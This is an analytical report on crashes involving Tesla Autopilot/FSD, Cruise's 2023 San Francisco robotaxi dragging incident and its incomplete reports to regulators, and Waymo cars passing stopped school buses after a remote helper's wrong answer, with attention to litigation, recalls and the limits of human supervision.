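McGee knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that stopping at stop signs was his job. Tesla pointed out that he had braked for that sign dozens of times. But he also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. A driver can understand who is responsible and still be wrong about what the car will do, and his belief about the car probably has more influence on whether he looks up.

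Tesla's publicity encouraged that belief. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car would recognise "something dense that it is going to hit" and should avoid it, whatever the object was. In a video, the company stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

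There is no evidence that McGee saw the video or heard any of these statements, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched online videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, blamed the crash on his confusion and complacency, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confuses drivers. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The same share of two million owners would be 140,000 people.

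The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. NHTSA noted that other manufacturers generally prefer words such as "assist". A federal judge in California also called the name misleading in May 2025, in a case about a Model S driver who died when the car hit a fire engine in 2023. Tesla settled that case before trial, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report.

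It is therefore plausible that names and advertising reduce attention, but the size of the effect is unknown. McGee's three months of driving with the system may have influenced him more than anything Tesla said. He had frequent strikeouts without any accident, which could have taught him that the warnings did not matter, much as uneventful laps may have reassured the operator in Tempe.

### How the jury reached $243 million

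On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm itself, at $59 million for Benavides Leon's side and $70 million for Angulo. Expert Institute, a legal services firm, gives the calculation:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its conduct. Tesla owed the full amount regardless of McGee's share of the blame, which brought its total to about $243 million. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

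The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* distinguishes the Key Largo case because the people hurt were bystanders. They had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, so Tesla could blame McGee but not them.

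### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness was the sole cause of the crash. In its post-trial motion it also objected that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Musk's statements, other accidents and missing crash data. In October 2025, after that motion, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, because an independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) describes the sanctions and a brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla.

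The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find both that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

Allies of both sides disagree about how liability affects innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability rewards companies for making safer products, Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Neither effect is easy to measure. The Chamber's argument is stronger against the braking claim, which would have required something no manufacturer sold, than against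 the monitoring claim.

The damages may be reduced even if the verdict stands. Tesla argues that Florida law bars punitive damages in this case or, if not, caps them at three times the compensatory damages. It also argues that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of the compensatory damages. Finally, it objects that the jury awarded Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million.

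| Possible outcome if Tesla remains liable | Compensatory ($ million) | Punitive ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| Tesla's own ceiling for compensation, no punitive damages | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The cap would lower the award only if it is based on the $42.57 million that Tesla owes, because three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the award. Tesla and the three states therefore insist on the smaller figure. On 9 November 2026, Curley (2026) reported that Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, so the question remained open. According to Fintool, Tesla has told investors that the sum set aside for the case is "immaterial".

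### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA had begun investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. It found that Autopilot took over much of the driving and was easy to switch on, but its controls did too little to keep drivers attentive. In many of the crashes, drivers braked or swerved late or not at all.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and added checks on the driver. The updated software could also suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cummings thought suspension would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would have lost access to Autosteer before that day. The update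 still did not confine Autosteer to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. It cited crashes in updated cars and its own tests of such cars. In a letter to Tesla, it counted 20 crashes since the recall. The update therefore did not end the problem, but nobody can tell from that count whether crashes became rarer without knowing the miles driven before and after the update. An over-the-air fix can reach nearly every car within weeks, but Digital Trends rightly warns against treating delivery as proof that the fix worked.

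### When the cameras cannot see

FSD relies entirely on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and alert the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine how well this software worked. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, which covers about 3.2 million cars.

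NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The true number of crashes may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented the company from identifying such crashes consistently.

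The driver also depends on the car to report when its cameras can't see well enough. An attentive driver can see fog, but may not know how much fog makes the cameras unreliable, and low sun may impair a camera more than a person's eyes. The software that detects poor visibility is also partly a learned model, and it uses the same cameras. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) therefore asks Tesla for that software's training data, thresholds, misses and false alarms. A condition that hides a vehicle from the driving software may also keep the detection software from recognizing the problem, just as glare affected both the model and the reviewer in the factory example.

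Reducing false alarms can also weaken the warning. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A silent yellow message is less annoying if it appears often, but much easier to miss, particularly for a driver who is looking elsewhere.

The same letter, dated 2 July 2026, suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they needed to intervene. It quotes 15 examples of publicity and asks whether each implies that FSD is more capable than it is. When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel. These messages are harder to excuse than the name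 "Autopilot", because they describe behaviour that driver monitoring is supposed to prevent. Tesla has offered to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but has kept the old name in the United States.

### A sleeping driver and a pressed accelerator

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing part of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. When Digital Trends described the crash, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and the driver's statement was the main evidence that it was. He may have been mistaken, or may have wanted to reduce his own share of the blame.

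If the car's data confirm his account, FSD failed to respond to a brightly marked closure, and the monitoring failed to stop a sleeping driver from continuing. If FSD was off, the crash would provide little evidence of how well either system works.

A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) identifies the system as FSD and reports that NHTSA is also investigating. The finding does not establish whether the driver meant to press the accelerator.

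A driver who sees danger must be able to overrule the software at once, so the car will obey a mistaken or panicked command just as readily. Crashes that drivers cause by intervening count against human supervision, as do the sound castings that inspectors wrongly scrap.

McGee's intervention also did harm, though less abruptly. By raising the speed from 45 to 62 mph, he nearly doubled the car's kinetic energy, and his foot on the accelerator kept the cruise control from braking. Autosteer kept the car in its lane, so he could control the speed without having to steer. A system that gave a loud warning and then ended Autosteer after a long override would have made it clearer that he was now driving.

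## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved before anyone could check

Uber and Tesla each relied on a person in the driver's seat, but Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, did not. From September 2021 it ran a taxi service in San Francisco with no one at the wheel and no one monitoring each car continuously from elsewhere. A car in difficulty could connect to remote assistance, a team of contractors in Arizona whose job was to advise cars rather than drive them.

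On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car ran over a woman whom another car had just struck. It stopped, then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise (2024) filed two reports on the crash with a California regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed what the company told officials afterwards. Cruise commissioned both reports when it needed to win back regulators' trust. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merges their timelines, adds a safety engineer's criticism, and advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light.

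### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

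| Seconds from robotaxi's impact | Woman and Nissan | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −7.7 | | Predicts that she will cross its lane; keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | | Tracking of her becomes intermittent |
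| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | | Orders braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | | Hits her at 18.6 mph; software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | | Stops |
| 1.83 | | Starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | | Comes to rest |

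### Before the impact

The robotaxi's sensors had detected the woman more than half a minute earlier, and the software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. A learned model then predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived, so the car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing in front of it.

The prediction was correct, but acting on it was a poor choice. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down, or do whatever else is necessary for that person's safety, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken that rule. The extra speed also left the car less room to stop, which it soon needed, since braking from 13.5 mph takes little more than half the distance of braking from 18.4 mph.

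The software also predicted the paths of the woman and the Nissan, and from 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, those paths were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other, so the robotaxi did not slow down when the woman stopped in front of the Nissan or when the Nissan struck her.

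Within a second of that first collision, the software began to lose track of her, perhaps because a person tumbling over a car roof probably looks unlike nearly every pedestrian in the training data. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and it braked because it had detected something in the road ahead. Cruise had at least chosen a cautious default. After a collision, its software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian, whereas Uber's had assumed that unidentified objects would stay where they were.

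Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the woman if it had ordered braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time to stop, but that is true only if it needed no time to recognise her. A car that waited for her to land would very likely have hit her, though at a lower speed if it had reacted faster than this one did. A car that responded to the Nissan's collision would have had two more seconds. Exponent says in its summary that the crash might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

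A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, and the Nissan struck her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. But Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### Why the car moved again

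Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on the type of object, the side of the car it hit and the likely severity. The right response to this collision was an emergency stop. When the software classified an impact as less severe, the car instead pulled over to the outermost lane to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

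The software classified this impact as less severe because it misjudged where the woman was. Lidar detects objects close to the car poorly because the car's body blocks its view. Just before impact, the lidar units used by the collision system detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Even then the car had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. Its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed. The car operated as designed, but it relied on an incorrect map and an incorrect estimate of its position.

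Koopman puts more weight on the fact that the software had tracked a person until another car hit her a few feet away, then made no use of that information when it decided whether to drive on. Exponent says that the lost label made no difference, because the software would have responded in the same way to an unidentified object. Both can be right, because the woman's position mattered even though the label did not. Having tracked her until she was hit nearby, the software had enough information to justify keeping the car still until it located her.

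A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. At 3.8 seconds, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The dragging ended when a check for mechanical trouble found that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a place to pull over.

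### Five hundredths of a second

The car stood still for 0.05 seconds, far too briefly for anyone to intervene. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging her. One of them saw the woman "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps, according to notes of an internal interview the following week, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. (Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them.)

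If an operator had connected at five seconds with a working stop button and reacted in 1.5 seconds, the time assumed for the drivers in Tempe and Key Largo, the command would have arrived at 6.5 seconds, after the wheel check had begun to stop the car. The video also reached Arizona with a slight delay. Faster or more attentive staff could therefore have done little, because Cruise had designed the car to make the dangerous decision before bringing in a person.

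Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until the system knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath. This would have involved the remote staff in one decision, at a point when waiting would have done almost no harm. A stationary car blocks traffic, and Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded Cruise cars had encouraged the company to get them out of the way quickly. But collisions with pedestrians are rare, so the rule would block only a few lanes, and that disruption would be worth accepting. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, counted five such collisions among the 2,759 reports that it analysed.

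Waiting would have helped only if the person in Arizona had then made the right decision. That seems likely, given what two people there reportedly saw and heard. But remote assistance described the event as a "minor collision", and Cruise's incident team rated it minor for almost two hours. The first clip the car sent was three seconds long and showed only the collision. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did two minutes after the crash. Koopman wants remote staff to make that call whenever they have any reason to think someone is hurt.

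He also proposes that, before a crash, a car should not accelerate towards a person just because a model predicts with high confidence that she will move, and that it should treat an accident in the next lane as a danger to itself. He thinks Cruise removed safety drivers too early, since a driver could have slowed down before the impact and would almost certainly have stopped the car from moving afterwards.

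### Whether anyone could have designed for it

Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the accident an "edge case". The next day, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify grounding them.

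This view has some merit, because the number of possible accidents has no limit and engineers could never write a response to each one. Few would have listed a pedestrian who crosses safely, stops in the next lane, is hit there and is thrown back.

The objection is much weaker against Koopman's main proposal, that a car should stay put after hitting a possible pedestrian. This rule covers this accident and others that nobody has imagined, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee how a person ends up under a car. It was also quick to build. By early November, Cruise had a software update that, it told NHTSA, would have kept the car still.

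### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Regulators see less of a robotaxi company's operations than its remote staff do, and they depend on the company for most of what they know. On the morning after the crash, Cruise knew the crucial fact but did not clearly tell them.

Some of its contractors had known within the hour. One who went to the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took more than 100 photographs and videos. His supervisors had him bring in his phone instead of posting the images to the usual channel. The director of systems integrity worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman beneath it, and at 3:45 a.m. told an online "war room" of 77 people. Managers discussed this at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. By the time the day's briefings began, more than 100 employees had heard about it.

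Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. The company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. Well into the afternoon, its press team was still telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman.

Cruise had a 45-second video of the whole event, and its staff planned to play it for officials and let it "speak for itself". In a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". At the briefing, the presenter's internet connection kept failing. He paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

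An hour later Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's driverless permit. The two sides still disagree about how much of the video was shown. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who were there recall playing the full version, perhaps with interruptions, and an examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the matter. Two employees recalled that the closest anyone came to explaining the movement was to say that the car had gone to a minimal risk condition, and a listener could not have known from that phrase that a woman was under the car.

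That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They noticed the car's movement, asked to see the video again and questioned Cruise about what they had seen. This is decent evidence that the company was not trying to keep the footage from everybody. But officials needed a good connection and an alert viewer to learn of the movement, when Cruise could have told them about it in one sentence.

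The written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's one-day report left out the dragging, although a senior lawyer and the communications director had received the draft for approval. A paralegal filed the ten-day report without review, stating there was nothing to update. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video an hour before filing the first report, but did not describe the dragging in a crash report until 3 November. The DMV received the video on 13 October, after asking for it.

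Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators, and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, although some employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

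A later criminal case suggests that finding was too lenient. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility in November 2024 for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise's own lawyers had not found such intent. The charge concerned the written report rather than the meetings, however, and a company may accept such a charge partly to avoid a trial.

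### Suspension, recall and fines

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately. It said that the car's behaviour showed a risk to the public and that Cruise had failed to disclose the movement, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise could still test in California with a driver at the wheel. Within days, it stopped driverless operations everywhere. In early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles because of the pull-over defect.

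Vogt resigned. Cruise said nine other people left in December, including leaders of its legal, government affairs and safety teams. That month it also announced that it would cut 24% of its workforce.

The financial penalties came more slowly. In January 2024 Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, $75,000 to settle a claim that it had withheld information. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, dated September 2024, imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete crash reports. It also required Cruise to report regularly for two years on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures. The criminal case added a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms. These penalties are for failing to disclose information. The official documents record no fine for running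 the woman over or dragging her. They also record no settlement with her, though the two sides could have reached one privately.

### Why GM left the robotaxi business

On 10 December 2024, fourteen months after the crash, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and merge the unit's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024). The two federal penalties totaled $2 million, about 0.02% of that sum, so they can hardly have influenced the decision.

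The crash itself probably contributed least to Cruise's troubles. Cruise had a fix for the defect within about a month, and it could argue that the Nissan's driver had started the chain of events. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it might still have lost its permit for a time, because the DMV had a separate safety ground for the suspension. But it would have kept more of its credibility and probably more of its managers.

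Koopman thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. That is persuasive for the 2023 shutdown, but less so for GM's decision a year later to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, because a suspension can be lifted and GM could have kept funding the unit until then. Krisher (2024) notes in *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* that the unit was losing money, and it would have needed much more money before it could earn any.

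These causes are also hard to separate. The suspension kept Cruise's driverless cars off San Francisco's streets while competitors carried on, which weakened the business case. GM also had no reason to dwell on the scandal when it explained itself to investors. Most likely, Cruise lost its permit and its leaders because of the silence about the dragging, and GM then considered the cost of a recovery and decided not to pay it.

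## Waymo in Austin, 2025–2026: a remote helper's wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, sent a question to a remote helper in Michigan, and waited for the answer. The helper gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus. In the Cruise case, by contrast, remote staff connected too late to affect what the car did.

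The car belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google and the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo needs so few agents only because they do not watch the road, whereas Uber had needed an operator in each car.

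### How a car gets help

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote helpers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from a company that runs driverless trucks. Waymo's reply, in the same set of letters, describes how a request for remote help works.

When the software comes across an ambiguous scene, it sends a request, sometimes even if its confidence is high enough to proceed. A dispatch system passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. Tasks range in complexity from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while the agent looks at the scene and enters a reply, and it usually resolves the question before the agent answers. Replies take seconds on average, and the software can use or reject them. The agent then returns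 to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

This is remote assistance. In teleoperation, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes, so any delay in the connection is much more dangerous. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver would face that delay twice, first in receiving the video and then in sending a command back. At 30 mph, a car would travel about 4 m during the shorter round trip and 6.7 m during the longer one. The same delay hardly matters when the car has stopped to request help.

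Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

A Waymo agent sees only what a car sends, so the software determines when a person reviews a situation. The agent does not approve each decision, as a person in the loop usually would, and cannot step in on noticing a problem, as a person on the loop usually would. If the software is wrong but has high confidence in its output, the car may never send a request for help.

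### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended the two stop arms on the driver's side. The street has no central divider, and Texas law required drivers coming the other way to stop as well.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car, travelling east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed.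 In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. The morning was clear, so bad weather and darkness can't have caused it. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, or may have assumed from the passing traffic that the way was open. The prompt also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the agent's "No" could have been an answer to either one.

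The wrong "No" sent an empty car past boarding children, which was more dangerous than the slightly longer wait a wrong "Yes" would have caused. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car near a school bus. This would add some work for the agents and some delay to traffic, but both seem small compared with the risk.

Waymo's other protection is that the car can reject bad advice. Its letter gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to cross it. The software therefore had its own evidence against the suggestion. In Austin, the software requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. The ability to refuse a dangerous path gives much less protection against a false statement of fact. *Remote Back Seat Operators*,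 a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances on this point, and the doubt seems justified.

The agent turned a correct output into an error, which is the risk illustrated by the review calculation at the start. The software was partly at fault too, because flashing lights and extended stop arms are a standard signal, and a driverless car should recognise them in daylight without help.

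### An earlier fault in the software

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months, and Waymo's explanation of the earlier cases does not involve its remote helpers. On 22 September 2025, a car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It halted, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation that the regulator opened in response to a media report of the incident.

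The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its buses' stop-arm cameras. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November the district had documented 19 violations. In one, a Waymo car drove past the bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car, while the pupil was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

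Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The driving software had long included features to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. Keeping clear of buses is normally safe, and became dangerous only when combined with a wrong prediction. Because the software had already calculated what to do, there was no obvious trigger for it to request human help.

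Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that their cars were passing school buses more often. An individual agent could hardly have spotted that trend. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

The filing may not explain every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. But Austin's count goes back to the first week of classes in August, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of these violations happened before the August release, something else caused them.

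Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars' behaviour reflects badly on Waymo whether it was old or new. If the cars had always behaved this way, the company had either missed the problem or not fixed it. If the behaviour was new, Waymo's testing had failed to catch it, and the millions of miles its cars had driven safely with older software had not predicted it.

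### After the correction

The violations continued. The district complained that five of the first 19 it recorded came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which reassured it about software updates. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. By mid-January the district had recorded 24 in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

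On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

As with Tesla's recall, this shows that the problem continued but not whether it became rarer. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before Waymo corrected it, and the period afterwards had lasted almost a year. If there were ten incidents in the first two months and twelve in the next twelve months, most would have happened after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%.

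Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time, and violations lead to citations only if somebody records them. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while Atlanta relied on people happening to see a violation.

A software update can correct a bad prediction in every car, but it does not stop an agent from giving a wrong answer. Waymo says in its letter that it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires more training before the agent returns. But if the wording of the prompt or a poor picture misled the agent in Michigan, the next agent could make the same mistake. Six weeks before that incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo what part remote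 assistance played in decisions to pass a stopped bus. The recall query is meant to establish what caused the later violations, and until it does, nobody outside Waymo can say how many were the agents' fault.

Lung and Carlson report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo also maintains its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break the law there perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encounter, which NHTSA also asked. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, so robotaxis are not the only vehicles that commit this offence, but one bus stop is not enough to estimate a rate.

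The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Koopman, who notes that it could instead have put drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. The request was reasonable, even though Waymo could argue that some of its passengers would then have travelled with more dangerous human drivers. The district wanted a pause of a few hours on school days in one city, and a previous correction had not fully worked.

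### Who answers, and from where

Markey's office reported in March 2026 that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents worked in the Philippines, where they needed a local driving licence but not an American one. Its most experienced agents, who deal with collisions and the police, were all in the United States.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Reported one-way delay (milliseconds) |
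|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Motional | United States | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no comparable threshold for remote assistance. The agent was in Michigan and the bus was standing still, so a missing American licence or a slow connection probably didn't contribute to the error in Austin, though the report raises both possibilities. Licences are still a fair concern in general, because a driver trained abroad may never have learned when to stop for an American school bus.

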